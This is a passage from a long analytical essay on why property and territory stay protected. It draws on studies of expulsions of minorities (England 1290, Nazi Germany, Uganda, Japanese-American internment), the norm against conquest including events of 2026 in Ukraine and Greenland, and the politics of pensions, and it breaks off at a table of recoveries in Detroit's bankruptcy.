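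The outsider's advantage has to be hard to copy and impossible to seize. Muslims had privileged access to the markets that grew up around the pilgrimage to Mecca, and nobody could steal their network of contacts across the Indian Ocean. Hindus could compete with Muslim traders on land, where each merchant could carry goods part of the way and sell them to the next, but they could not divide a sea voyage this way. Locals also have to share in the gains. Almost any Muslim could enter the trade, so competition kept merchants from charging very high prices for long.

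English Jews met none of these conditions. The king could seize their loans, Italians could provide credit, and the restrictions on lending kept interest rates so high that the lenders were hated and profitable to rob.

Jha tested the idea by comparing 59 towns that had been medieval trading ports with other Indian towns. About 10 per cent of the ports had a Hindu-Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with about 40 per cent of the others. After allowing for geography and political history, he estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots and were around 25 percentage points less likely to have any. Merchants might have chosen towns that were already peaceful, so he also used natural harbours on the medieval coastline as an instrument and found similar results. A sheltered inlet made a town more likely to become a port but presumably did not make its people more tolerant.

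These estimates cover riots rather than takings by a ruler, and they do not measure whether Muslims in the ports kept their property. Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of the sea trade by the early eighteenth century, so on a strict version of the profit view, the peace should have ended then. Yet the ports were still more peaceful two hundred years later, even where silt had closed the harbour. Jha's explanation is that people in the ports had built guilds, charities and joint businesses that kept Hindus and Muslims useful to each other. In Surat, for example, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, took up lines of business that their Hindu neighbours avoided. People may therefore stay useful to each other for longer if they have time to find new ways to be useful before the old one disappears.

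### Lost skills or lost trust

Expelling a useful minority usually damages the economy, but that damage alone doesn't support the general-rule argument. A factory that loses its engineers will produce less even if every other owner feels safe. Supporting the argument requires evidence that people who have lost nothing stop investing, hide their wealth or send it abroad because they fear being next.

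The best measurements come from Nazi Germany. The Nazis used the word "Aryanization" for driving Jews out of businesses and transferring their property to non-Jews. In 1932 people of Jewish origin held 15.8 per cent of senior management positions in firms listed in Berlin, though Jews were 0.8 per cent of the population. No law explicitly forced private firms to dismiss these managers before 1938, but about a third were gone within the first year of Nazi rule, and practically all by 1938.

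Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, collected daily share prices and the names of senior managers for 655 firms. At the average firm with Jewish managers, they had made up 22 per cent of management. After 1933 such a firm's share price fell by about 10 per cent relative to firms that had no Jewish managers, and it had not recovered ten years later. Its dividends fell by about 7.5 per cent. Prices fell only at firms where the Jewish managers had supplied much of the university education or many of the connections to other companies, which suggests that the loss of skill caused the fall. Altogether, the expulsion of Jewish managers cut the value of listed firms by about 1.8 per cent of Germany's national product.

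Huber and colleagues also tested whether firms that had employed no Jewish managers did worse when other firms in the same region or industry lost their Jewish managers. The effects were slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is one of the few direct tests of spillover, but it would miss a fear that affected the whole country equally, because all share prices would have fallen together.

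Share prices of companies that Germans regarded as Jewish fell after 1935 but had recovered by 1943, by which time non-Jews had taken over all the companies. Investors seem to have thought the danger depended on who owned the companies, and to have considered the same assets safe again once the owners had changed.

Exchange controls made it hard for Germans to move money abroad, and rearmament raised profits, so share prices could have stayed strong even if some owners were anxious. Even so, the economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argued in 2006 that the regime usually respected the property of non-Jewish industrialists and offered them guarantees when it wanted them to invest. There were exceptions, such as in 1933, when the regime forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers, who was not Jewish, to give up his patents and most of his company.

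Under Turkey's wealth tax of 1942, officials often assessed non-Muslims at several times the rate for Muslims with similar wealth, and sent people who could not pay to labour camps. Seven Ağır and Cihan Artunç found in 2019 that the tax closed many non-Muslim firms and discouraged non-Muslims from starting new ones. Muslims were apparently not afraid to invest, since they founded businesses in their place, though these tended to fail sooner than the ones they replaced.

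### Uganda and California

In August 1972 Uganda's president, Idi Amin, gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave. The order at first covered only those without Ugandan citizenship, but officials rejected the papers of many who thought they were citizens. Asians made up less than 1 per cent of the population and owned 90 per cent of the businesses, according to figures cited by Huber and colleagues. Amin gave shops and factories to soldiers and other supporters, many of whom sold the stock and did not know how to replace it. Sugar production, which two Asian families had dominated, had almost ceased by the early 1980s.

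Most of this damage would have occurred even if no other owner had been frightened, but other owners did have reason to be. In December 1972 Amin seized British-owned companies and tea estates, and his soldiers robbed and killed many African Ugandans during the following years. Uganda is the case most like the unravelling that the general-rule argument predicts. It is hard to say whether the first taking caused the later ones, because a ruler with an undisciplined army and no courts to restrain him might have robbed all these people whomever he robbed first. After 1986 a new government returned thousands of properties to Asian owners, partly to attract investment, so it evidently thought the expulsion was still harming the country.

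In 1942 the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast and confined them in camps, although about two thirds were American citizens. Many had only days to sell their farms, shops and fishing boats. Under a 1948 law, the government eventually paid them about $37 million, far less than most estimates of their losses.

Their usefulness to consumers did not save them, because it made them competitors of white farmers. An official of a Californian growers' association told a magazine that year that his members wanted the Japanese gone for selfish reasons. In Hawaii, people of Japanese descent were more than a third of the population, and the economy could hardly have run without them. The army detained fewer than 2,000 of them, although Hawaii was where Japan had attacked. The comparison suggests that being hard to replace matters more than being productive,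 but it isn't a clean test of usefulness, because shipping so many people to the mainland would also have been difficult and the commander in Hawaii opposed it.

Nothing indicates that the removals made other Americans doubt their titles. Economists have studied what the people in the camps later earned, but hardly anyone has measured how other owners responded, perhaps because there was so little sign of a response. White farmers took over much of the land. In 1988 Congress apologized and gave each survivor $20,000. This fits the conscience view better than the other views, but it came more than forty years too late to protect anyone's farm.

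### Safe for some in Mexico

The general-rule argument assumes that investors care whether property is secure in general. Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer challenge this in *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), a study of Mexico from 1876 to 1929. They argue that an investor only needs to know that the government will respect his own property. A government can therefore sell security to individual favoured owners and withhold it from everyone else.

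Someone still has to punish the government if it cheats a favoured owner. Haber, Razo and Maurer think a third party can do this if it shares the owner's profits and the government needs its support. Under Porfirio Díaz, who dominated Mexico from 1876 to 1911, politicians and their relatives sat on the boards of the leading banks. Suppose a bank earns 100 a year because the government keeps out competitors, and pays 20 to a group of powerful governors. If Díaz seized the bank, the governors would lose that income and might back a rival. The banker can therefore trust Díaz not to seize the bank without trusting Mexican law, and he has no reason to care what happens to a village that doesn't share profits with a governor.

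Many villages lost their land under Díaz. Private companies surveyed supposedly vacant land and kept up to a third of it as their fee, and commercial estates expanded onto fields that villagers had long used. Investment in railways, banks and factories grew rapidly at the same time.

Civil war followed in the 1910s. Haber, Razo and Maurer find that investment in manufacturing recovered quickly once the worst fighting was over, and that oil output rose through most of the conflict, whereas the ordinary theory would predict that investment collapsed until stable government returned. Oil companies could appeal to Washington, and in the 1920s factory owners benefited from unions whose leaders had influence with the government and whose members had jobs to lose. During the war, governments plundered the banks, which had no such protection. Factory owners kept investing even though they had just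 seen this happen.

This is probably the strongest evidence against a large spillover, but it also shows that dispossessed people can themselves endanger those who took their land, which the general-rule argument leaves out. In the state of Morelos, villagers who had lost land to sugar estates joined Emiliano Zapata's army and helped ruin the estates. That fits the power view, since the villagers had more leverage than the planters had thought.

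### Whether foreign firms notice

Foreign firms should react quickly when a government seizes another firm's property, because they can choose another country. Investors do learn from what happens to others. Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found in 2011 that countries received less foreign investment after investors took them to the World Bank's arbitration centre, and even less if they lost the case.

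Rachel Wellhausen argues in *The Shield of Nationality* (2015) that firms treat a broken contract as a warning mainly when the victim comes from their own country, because governments often pick targets by nationality. Firms from elsewhere may see no added risk to themselves, and some gain when a competitor leaves. A government that hosts firms from many countries can therefore cheat one group and still rely on the rest for investment. Her argument is compatible with a finding that total investment falls after a breach, since that can happen even if only the victim's compatriots are deterred.

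Koyama recounts the argument of Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast that medieval rulers were tempted to rob individual foreign merchants because they lost little if one merchant stayed away. Merchant guilds deterred this by ordering all their members to stay away. The guilds had to be able to punish members who kept trading, which would have been unnecessary if every robbery had been enough to frighten off the other merchants.

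### How large the chance of unravelling is

The cases here suggest that other owners are unlikely to fear for their own property when the victims are easy to tell apart from them. Investors bought shares in Aryanized companies, Muslims opened shops in Turkey, and Mexican factory owners invested after the government had seized the banks' money. Fear did spread to people who resembled the victims, such as other moneylenders or firms of the same nationality.

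The size of the risk is much harder to estimate. In England in 1290, Germany after 1933, and Turkey and the United States in 1942, a state took property from a separable group without setting off a general flight from property among the majority. But if each taking had carried a 10 per cent risk of unravelling, there would still have been about a two in three chance of seeing none in four cases. If Uganda counts as an unravelling, the observed rate is one in five. In the earlier example, a risk of 2.5 per cent was enough to deter the strong, and five cases are too few to show whether the real risk is above or below that level.

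The cases are also a biased sample. Rulers choose victims whose neighbours they expect to stay calm, and nobody records the takings they considered but judged too dangerous. The average risk of frightening other owners is therefore probably higher across all possible takings than in those that happened. This offers some reassurance to owners who resemble their neighbours, but very little to those who don't.

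## Small states and the rule against conquest

A property owner inside a country can hope for help from a court, but a small country has no court that can send police against an invader. If it keeps its land beside much stronger neighbours, something else must be protecting it. Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars. Luxembourg still has an army of only about a thousand, yet hardly anyone there expects a third occupation.

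### How often states die

In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a country's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another country. She starts from a standard list of states since 1816, which includes only countries with at least half a million people and diplomatic recognition. Before 1920, recognition meant having missions from both Britain and France. Of the 202 states on the list, 50 died, 35 of them violently. The list leaves out many kingdoms that Europeans colonized, because Britain and France had never sent them a mission.

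*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) gives higher figures than Fazal's 2004 estimates. It reports that about a quarter of all states died violently between 1816 and 1945, and that one state disappeared every three years on average. The world now has about three times as many states, so at the old rate it would lose about one a year. But violent deaths almost stopped after 1945, and the 2004 estimates put a state's risk since then at about 6 per cent of the earlier risk.

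Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently. Each rival may prefer the buffer to stay independent, but each fears that the other will seize it first, and neither can credibly promise not to. Poland's neighbours, for example, divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Location may not fully explain the difference. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, discuss territorial disputes as another cause of state death, and *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) considers whether such disputes explain both why a country is a buffer and why it dies.

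Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. In *How States Die* (2025), Lemke found no link, using a wider list that includes territories without diplomatic recognition. These findings fit poorly with the simplest form of the power view, which implies that the weakest states disappear first. But a weak state may survive because no stronger state wants its land, just as Clara kept her marsh until someone found copper.

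Trade gave states little protection either. African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with European empires lost their independence more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern states where those empires kept embassies and consulates. Europeans apparently put states without embassies in a separate category.

### When conquest stopped giving title

For centuries a conqueror could become the lawful owner of what he took. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that this changed with the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. Before the pact, the United States could fight Mexico partly over unpaid debts, keep California, and expect other countries to accept its title. A treaty signed under threat of force was valid, and neutral countries had to treat both sides alike. Once war was illegal, other countries could refuse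 to recognize a conquest and could impose sanctions on the conqueror. Hathaway and Shapiro call this kind of enforcement outcasting, because it shuts violators out of the benefits of cooperation.

The obvious objection is that Japan, Italy and Germany seized territory soon after signing the Kellogg-Briand Pact. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the Allies undid most of those conquests after 1945, though the Soviet Union kept the Baltic states and eastern Poland.

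The territorial integrity norm forbids states to change borders by force. It got its usual name from Mark Zacher's 2001 article *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, which dates the norm's success to the years after 1945. Zacher thought Western governments supported it because territorial wars had grown into world wars, and because they believed other nations had a right to govern themselves. Many poorer countries wanted protection for borders they could not easily defend.

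| Who counted | What they measured | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazal | States that disappeared | One every three years, 1816–1945 | Hardly any by violence |
| Zacher | Territorial wars after which land changed hands | About 80%, 1648–1945 | 30%, 1946–2000 |
| Hathaway and Shapiro | Conquests | One every ten months, 1816–1928 | One every four years since 1948 |
| Hathaway and Shapiro | Land conquered per year | About 114,000 square miles | About 5,800 square miles |

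### Seizures too small for a war

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman found only four attempts since 1945 to conquer a whole country: North Korea's attack on South Korea, North Vietnam's on South Vietnam, Indonesia's on East Timor and Iraq's on Kuwait. But he also found that states kept seizing parts of each other's territory, far more often than earlier studies had recognized. His new book draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

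Before 1945 a conqueror often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Today a government more often seizes a small area and hopes that the owner will not fight. Altman calls this a fait accompli. In a 2017 article he counted 112 such land grabs since 1918, compared with 13 cases in which a state gave up territory because of an open threat. In 1995, for example, the Philippines discovered that China had built huts on stilts on Mischief Reef, which both countries claimed and neither was guarding. China has since turned the reef into a military base.

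The table and Altman's data are compatible, because seizing a reef and seizing a whole country each count as one conquest. A small country is now much less likely to disappear, but it can still lose pieces of territory that would be unwise to fight over.

### Why conquest became rarer

Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a reason to avoid wars with each other, and they protect countries whose allies have them. Most small states have neither the weapons nor such an ally. Britain's nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Britain had to retake the islands with conventional forces. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror, as Russia's do by making other countries reluctant to fight it over Ukraine.

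Conquest may also have become unprofitable. A country can buy oil or grain more cheaply than it can occupy the people who produce them, especially if its soldiers could earn good wages at home. This explains why Germany would not want Luxembourg's steelworks today, but it also predicts that states will still seize whatever is valuable and poorly guarded. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that the material value of land mostly does not explain the seizures since 1945. They argue that states often take territory "to be seen seizing it", and that military officers may start such attempts to advance their careers.

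American power is harder to separate from the norm, because the United States did much to write and enforce the rule. According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death*, the United States imposed the norm on the world. President Woodrow Wilson promoted territorial integrity after the First World War, when, as Fazal notes, his country had finished its own conquests. The United States also made exceptions for its friends. In 1975, President Gerald Ford told Indonesia's President Suharto that he would not press him over East Timor. Indonesia invaded the next day and stayed for twenty-four years.

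The behaviour of newly independent states is better evidence that the rule had some force of its own. Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law* attributes the absolute ban on annexation to the decolonization of the 1950s and 1960s. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders Europeans had drawn, although many disliked them. Most had weak armies and neighbours with possible claims against them, so each gained from a rule that bound the others. The agreement resembles Hume's convention among rough equals, and the United States did not police it.

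In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke finds no fall in the death rate of recognized states in the developing world after 1945. Deaths did become rarer there among unrecognized territories, which the norm is not supposed to cover. In a short review of the book, Gleditsch points out that Lemke counts as state deaths some cases in which a rebel group replaces a government. Such a change need not move any border, so Lemke's result doesn't show that conquest remained common.

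The norm may also be older and less generous than its supporters think. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, traces restraint in conquest to nineteenth-century imperialism. In 1900, for example, the United States called for preserving China's territory while foreign powers competed for privileges there. Rivals can agree to leave a weak country's borders alone because each fears what the others would take.

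Fazal thinks most governments obey the norm for selfish reasons, such as fear of punishment or of a wider war. If so, the norm is mainly a case of the general-rule argument, and it protects a state's claim to its land but not necessarily the people who live there. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders let Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, enrich himself because he no longer needed an effective army to keep neighbours out.

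### Why Kuwait got its oil back

Iraq owed Kuwait about $14 billion after its war with Iran and accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil. It invaded on 2 August 1990 and within a week announced that it had annexed Kuwait. Kuwait could not have reversed this alone. The UN Security Council declared the annexation void and later authorized force, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out in early 1991.

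The countries that freed Kuwait had their own interests in doing so. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and Iraqi troops were now on the border of Saudi Arabia, which had even more. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, but other governments reimbursed about $54 billion of that. A president who cared nothing for Kuwaitis or international law could still have thought the war worth fighting, so Kuwait's recovery does not refute the power view.

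The rule against conquest made it easier to rescue Kuwait. Kuwait was a recognized member of the United Nations, so governments that disliked its ruling family could support it without accepting an American claim to police the Gulf. A UN commission also awarded $52.4 billion to victims of the invasion, which Iraq finished paying from its oil revenues in 2022. East Timor had declared independence only nine days before Indonesia invaded. It had no comparable legal standing or strategic value, and no country came to its defense.

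### When weak states took property from strong ones

Weak countries sometimes take property from owners in strong ones. Stephen Kobrin counted 1,535 foreign firms that 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. Many belonged to American or British companies, whose governments could have overwhelmed the army of the country that took the property.

A foreign mining company has leverage before it invests because it can still refuse. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the host government no longer needs to keep the original terms. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It is another commitment problem, in which the politically weak property holder is a rich foreign company.

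Governments had once been willing to use force to protect their citizens' property abroad. Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953, after he nationalized a British oil company. But when Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 over the Suez Canal, the United States made them withdraw, partly because it feared driving Arab countries towards the Soviet Union. The same fear later restrained the United States when foreign governments took American companies' property. A 1962 law required the president to cut off aid to countries that took American property without compensation, but presidents formally applied it only to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka.

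Companies often preferred a settlement too. They still wanted to buy the oil or sell their technical services, and a rival could take that business if they held out. By the 1970s the oil exporters could also retaliate by restricting supplies. Noel Maurer argues in *The Empire Trap* (2013) that open retaliation by Washington was rare partly because quieter pressure worked, and that American owners usually received reasonable compensation. Chile is a partial exception. In 1971 its government calculated that two American copper companies had earned so much excess profit that Chile owed them almost nothing. Washington responded by restricting Chile's credit and supporting the government's opponents. The military regime that seized power in 1973 paid the companies.

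Nationalizations fell sharply in the 1980s, when indebted governments needed foreign capital, and countries had signed more than 1,800 investment treaties by the end of the 1990s. Poor countries had kept many oilfields and mines that stronger states' companies wanted. The rule against conquest helped them do so by deterring invasion, but the Cold War also helped, and both protections could weaken.

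Venezuela nationalized its oil industry in 1976 and took over more foreign projects in 2007. Donald Trump later called this theft from the United States. In January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, and Trump said American companies would return to Venezuela's oilfields.

### Ukraine and Greenland in late 2026

In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia took Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and claimed to annex four more regions that it only partly controlled. In October 2022, 143 countries in the UN General Assembly condemned those annexations. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution condemning the invasion.

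By the autumn of 2026, American envoys were trying to negotiate a settlement. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) relays a report that Ukraine would drop its bid to join NATO in return for investment and European Union membership, while Russia would get sanctions relief. Talks resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, and *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia still demanded the part of Donetsk it had failed to conquer.

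The Americans then asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk) if it could join NATO. The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that nobody had raised this before. He refused to give up land voluntarily, but said he might put a complete settlement to a referendum if it included security guarantees, a strong army and money for reconstruction. According to Outlook India's *The Price Of Ukraine’s NATO Ambition*, no published plan specifies whether a withdrawal would mean recognizing Russian sovereignty. Later that month, the Ukrainian site Glavred, in *Trump Rushes to Make Peace by January*, relayed reports that Washington wanted a deal by early January and that the territorial talks were deadlocked. Trump denied setting a deadline.

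Greenland faced pressure from the guarantor itself, the United States. The island governs most of its own affairs within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States. *Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) describes Trump's repeated threats to annex it. In September the three governments reached an agreement that amends a 1951 defence treaty (White House, 2026). Trump claimed "permanent control" over the island's security, but *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Greenland and Denmark denied giving up sovereignty.

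Denmark's parliament approved the deal in November. The Saudi newspaper Okaz says in *Two New Bases and the Golden Dome* that the deal lets the United States build two bases and gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investments. The agreement has no end date, and no party can change it without the others' consent. It recognizes Greenlanders' right to self-determination, but an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and keep the defence commitments.

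Greenland therefore kept title to its territory but lost some control over its use. Denmark had accepted American bases for decades without being threatened, so it might have agreed to much of this anyway. But its consent was not fully free, because Trump had declined to rule out military or economic force.

Fazal warned in *Conquest Is Back* (2025), excerpted by RealClearWorld, that letting Russia keep Ukrainian land could tempt other powers to seize territory, particularly if other countries recognized the transfer. It is too early to know whether she is right. Ukraine has survived largely because it fought and others armed it, which fits the view that protection depends on power. But the rule against conquest also helped bring it that support.

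Whether other states recognize a conquest can matter long after they have failed to stop it. The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, though it did not fight to reverse it. When Soviet power collapsed, the three countries could reclaim their independence as states that had continued to exist under occupation. By Fazal's count, about half of the states eliminated by force after 1816 eventually regained independence. If the United States merely stopped defending Ukraine's claim to Donbas, Ukraine could still press the claim when Russia was weaker. A treaty in which Ukraine and its allies recognized the conquest would make that much harder.

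## Retirees: votes, or the prospect of growing old

African governments kept the colonial borders because each of them might one day need the rule. Workers have a similar but more certain reason to pay for pensions, since most of them will grow old. But retirees also vote, and many are workers' parents, so it is hard to tell which of these reasons explains why workers pay.

*Social Security in Theory and Practice (II)* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin 1999) counted about 166 countries with a public old-age pension. Many of these pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that this year's taxes on workers fund this year's payments to retirees. Workers could take the retirees' income by refusing to pay, and they would be better off the same month.

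### Pensions under dictators

If votes protect retirees, democracies should spend more on pensions than dictatorships do. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin tested this in *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), using data from 90 countries between 1960 and 1990. Full democracies spent 3.71 percentage points more of national income on pensions than complete non-democracies. But democracies were also richer and had older populations. Among countries with similar incomes and a similar share of people over 65, democracies spent 0.86 points less.

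Spain and Portugal were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, and their pension spending grew about as fast under dictatorship as afterwards. In Chile, General Pinochet's government added almost 40 percentage points to employers' payroll taxes between 1973 and 1975, apparently to keep up social spending while the economy shrank. When he moved workers into private accounts in 1981, the armed forces kept their own pension scheme. Among the case studies, only Greece fitted the voting explanation, because its pension spending hardly grew under the colonels and grew quickly a few years after they fell.

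Dictators may copy their democratic neighbours' pensions to discourage revolts, so elections abroad could still help retirees who have no vote. Total spending also doesn't show whether a government kept its promises to particular people. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that retirees receive pensions mainly because they can vote.

Retirees may have other kinds of political influence. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, point out that lobbying takes time, and retirees lose no wages by doing it. In a later voting model, *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin 2003), workers also care about issues affecting their own occupations, while retirees can concentrate on pensions. Being unproductive at work would then be a political advantage. But the 1999 paper also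 offers a simpler reason for the old to win, which is that everyone else expects to grow old.

### Why a forty-five-year-old votes for pensions

Retirees are a minority of voters, so even in a democracy they need allies among workers. If a pension system taxes each worker 1 unit a year from age 20 to 65 and then pays 2 units a year for eighteen years, a 20-year-old would pay 45 units and receive 36, ignoring interest. A 45-year-old has only 20 units left to pay for the same 36. Voting the pension down wouldn't refund past taxes, so anyone over 29 gains by keeping it.

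Galasso (1999), in *The U.S. Social Security System*, calculated what tax such voters would choose in a model of the American economy. As a population ages, fewer workers support each retiree, which makes pensions a worse deal for workers. But the middle voter is also closer to retirement. In Galasso's projection, that voter's age rises from 44 to 46. This effect outweighs the first, so the tax rises from 11.2 to 13.3 per cent of earnings.

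Guido Tabellini argues in *A Positive Theory of Social Security* that retirees find allies among the poor. Workers in his model care a little about their parents, and the children of poor retirees favor a pension that richer workers mostly pay for. He predicts larger pensions where incomes are more unequal, but Mulligan and colleagues found no such pattern in the 65 countries they could check.

### A bargain with people who are not yet born

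In *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, Samuelson (1958) imagined an economy in which goods spoil, so workers can't store anything for their old age. They can't save by lending to retirees either, who will die before the loan falls due. The people who could support today's workers later are still children or not yet born. Economists call this an overlapping-generations model, because each generation shares part of its life with the next.

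In a version with two stages of life, each worker gives 2 to the retired. If every generation is half as large again as the one before, there are three workers for every two retirees, and each retiree receives 3. Everyone pays 2 and later gets 3, although nobody has invested anything. (If generations shrank by half, everyone would pay 2 and get 1.)

A worker would do better still by keeping the 2 and collecting the 3 later. The retirees can't stop her. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, showed how selfish people might pay anyway if those who refuse are later refused themselves. Boldrin and Rustichini (1995), in *Equilibria with Social Security*, give a simple rule under which each worker pays only if everyone before her has paid. A worker who refuses then saves 2 and loses 3. Her successors are willing to punish her because, once anyone has refused, they expect nothing in old age and might as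 well keep their money.

This rule is fragile, because one selfish generation would end pensions for good. Under a milder rule, workers would withhold pensions only from retirees who had wrongly withheld them from others. As Galasso notes, such games have many possible outcomes. In one, nobody pays because nobody expects to be paid. The theory can therefore explain why a pension system lasts, but not why a country started one.

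A worker may also doubt that she will ever collect. Let *c* be what she pays now, *b* the benefit she would receive in the retiree's place, *q* the chance that she will stand in that place and that others will then pay her, and δ her discount factor. She pays if

δ*qb* ≥ *c*.

With *c* = 2, *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8, she pays only if *q* is at least 0.83.

| Chance of standing in the retiree's place and being paid (*q*) | Value today of the expected benefit (δ*qb*) | Cost today (*c*) | Result |
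|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2 | Pays |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | 2 | Pays |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 | Refuses |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |

The second row helps to explain Boldrin and Rustichini's finding that workers may keep a pension system going even when they all know that it will end one day and that some generation will pay without being repaid. If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of not being repaid, paying is still worthwhile, though the system has only about a one in three chance of lasting ten generations. If the end date were known, the last generation of workers would refuse to pay, so the generation before it would refuse too, and so would every earlier generation, back to the present one.

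*A Positive Theory of Social Security Based on Reputation* (Cooley and Soares 1999) applies this reasoning to elections. Workers who vote to stop paying destroy the next generation's confidence in the system, and so lose their own pensions. An earlier paper, *Will social security survive the baby boom?* (Cooley and Soares 1996), uses a similar model to study the retirement of the baby boomers in the United States. Voters in the model abolish the system because there are so many retirees to support, but they keep it if they would have to pay off current retirees first, since abolition then saves them much less. *Privatizing Social Security* (Cooley and Soares 1999) looks for ways to privatize the system that voters would accept, and all the ones it finds use government debt to shift some of the cost to people not yet born.

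### Parents and habits

Many workers would support their parents if the government did not. If a woman pays 2 in pension tax but no longer has to send her mother 1.5, her net cost is 0.5. She would accept the tax even if *q* were 0.5, because the expected benefit would be 1.2. Retirees without children receive pensions too, so kinship can't be the whole explanation. But a general rule that people adopt for their own parents will also cover a childless neighbour, much as the Married Women's Property Acts covered women with no living father.

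Habit matters because people plan around a pension for decades and can't start saving again at seventy. *Political and Economic Forces Sustaining Social Security* (Mulligan 2005) quotes President Franklin Roosevelt as saying that workers' contributions gave them a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my Social Security program".

In 1983 Congress raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but only people born in 1960 or later, who were then 23 or younger, had to wait the full two years. This fits an explanation based on habit, since they had forty years to adjust, but it also fits one based on votes, since few people that age vote and many of those affected were still children.

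### The man who lost his pension

Roosevelt was wrong about the legal right. Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, and he and his employers paid Social Security tax for about nineteen years. He became eligible for a pension in 1955, and the government deported him the next year because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). A 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported on such grounds, and the Court upheld it five to four.

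The U.S. Supreme Court majority thought that property rights in benefits would leave Congress too little room to adapt the system. It also described the expectation behind the system that many of today's workers would "in turn become beneficiaries". This prospect of role reversal did not protect Nestor. Few American voters could imagine becoming a deported foreign ex-Communist, so for them *q* was close to zero, and Congress could stop his pension without making anyone else's look less safe.

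In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Flemming* again when it reversed a lower court that had struck down another limit on benefits. Ordinary American retirees' protection must therefore come mostly from politics.

### Seizing savings before anyone retires

Some countries gave workers pension accounts invested in their own names, which look much more like property than Nestor's benefits did. In late 2008 Argentina's government took over the private accounts of about nine million people, worth roughly $25 billion, and promised them public pensions instead. The government said it was rescuing account holders from the financial crisis, while critics said it needed the cash. Argentine share prices fell sharply when the plan became known, so other owners may have feared for their own property, but markets were falling everywhere that month.

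Hungary let about three million people choose whether to keep their private pension accounts. Anyone who wanted to keep one had to say so in person by the end of January 2011 and would then stop earning new rights to a state pension, although employers would still have to pay the state contribution. About 97 per cent gave up their accounts, but they did not consent freely, because the government penalized refusal.

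In February 2014 Poland transferred about half the assets of its private pension funds, some 153 billion złoty, to the state. Most of these assets were government bonds, which the government cancelled. It credited the funds' members with future state pensions instead. The Constitutional Tribunal later upheld most of the reform, reasoning that the contributions had always been public money.

Neither the voting nor the role-reversal explanation fits these cases easily. The governments took the savings of workers, who are a majority of voters, while current retirees kept receiving their pensions. But the workers' loss was decades away and hard to estimate, since a state pension might turn out to be worth as much, whereas higher taxes would have hurt at once. The power view best explains why governments took these savings, because the members could not withdraw their money or move it abroad.

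### Greek pensioners and their government's creditors

Greece had about 2.7 million pensioners among 11 million people, which made them a large block of voters. But governments of different parties cut their pensions repeatedly between 2010 and 2016. A 2012 law, for example, took 5 to 20 per cent from pensions above €1,000 a month. In 2015 the country's highest administrative court ruled those cuts unconstitutional but refused to order general back payments, and the following year the government passed a new pension law that made further cuts.

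The eurozone governments and the International Monetary Fund were keeping Greece solvent, and they made the cuts a condition of further loans. In 2015 Greeks elected a party that had promised to resist, but it gave in within six months. The lenders' ability to withhold loans outweighed the pensioners' votes, as the power view predicts. The cuts took a smaller share of smaller pensions. Conscience could explain that, but so could the number of people who received them.

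### What Detroit paid its pensioners and bondholders

Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with debts of about $18 billion. Michigan's constitution forbids governments to reduce public pensions that workers have already earned, but Judge Steven Rhodes ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed Detroit to reduce them. The table gives the approximate recoveries under the plan he approved in November 2014.

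| What the city owed | Share of the claim recovered |
|---|---|
| Bonds backed by unlimited property taxes | 74% |
| Pensions of general employees | 60% |
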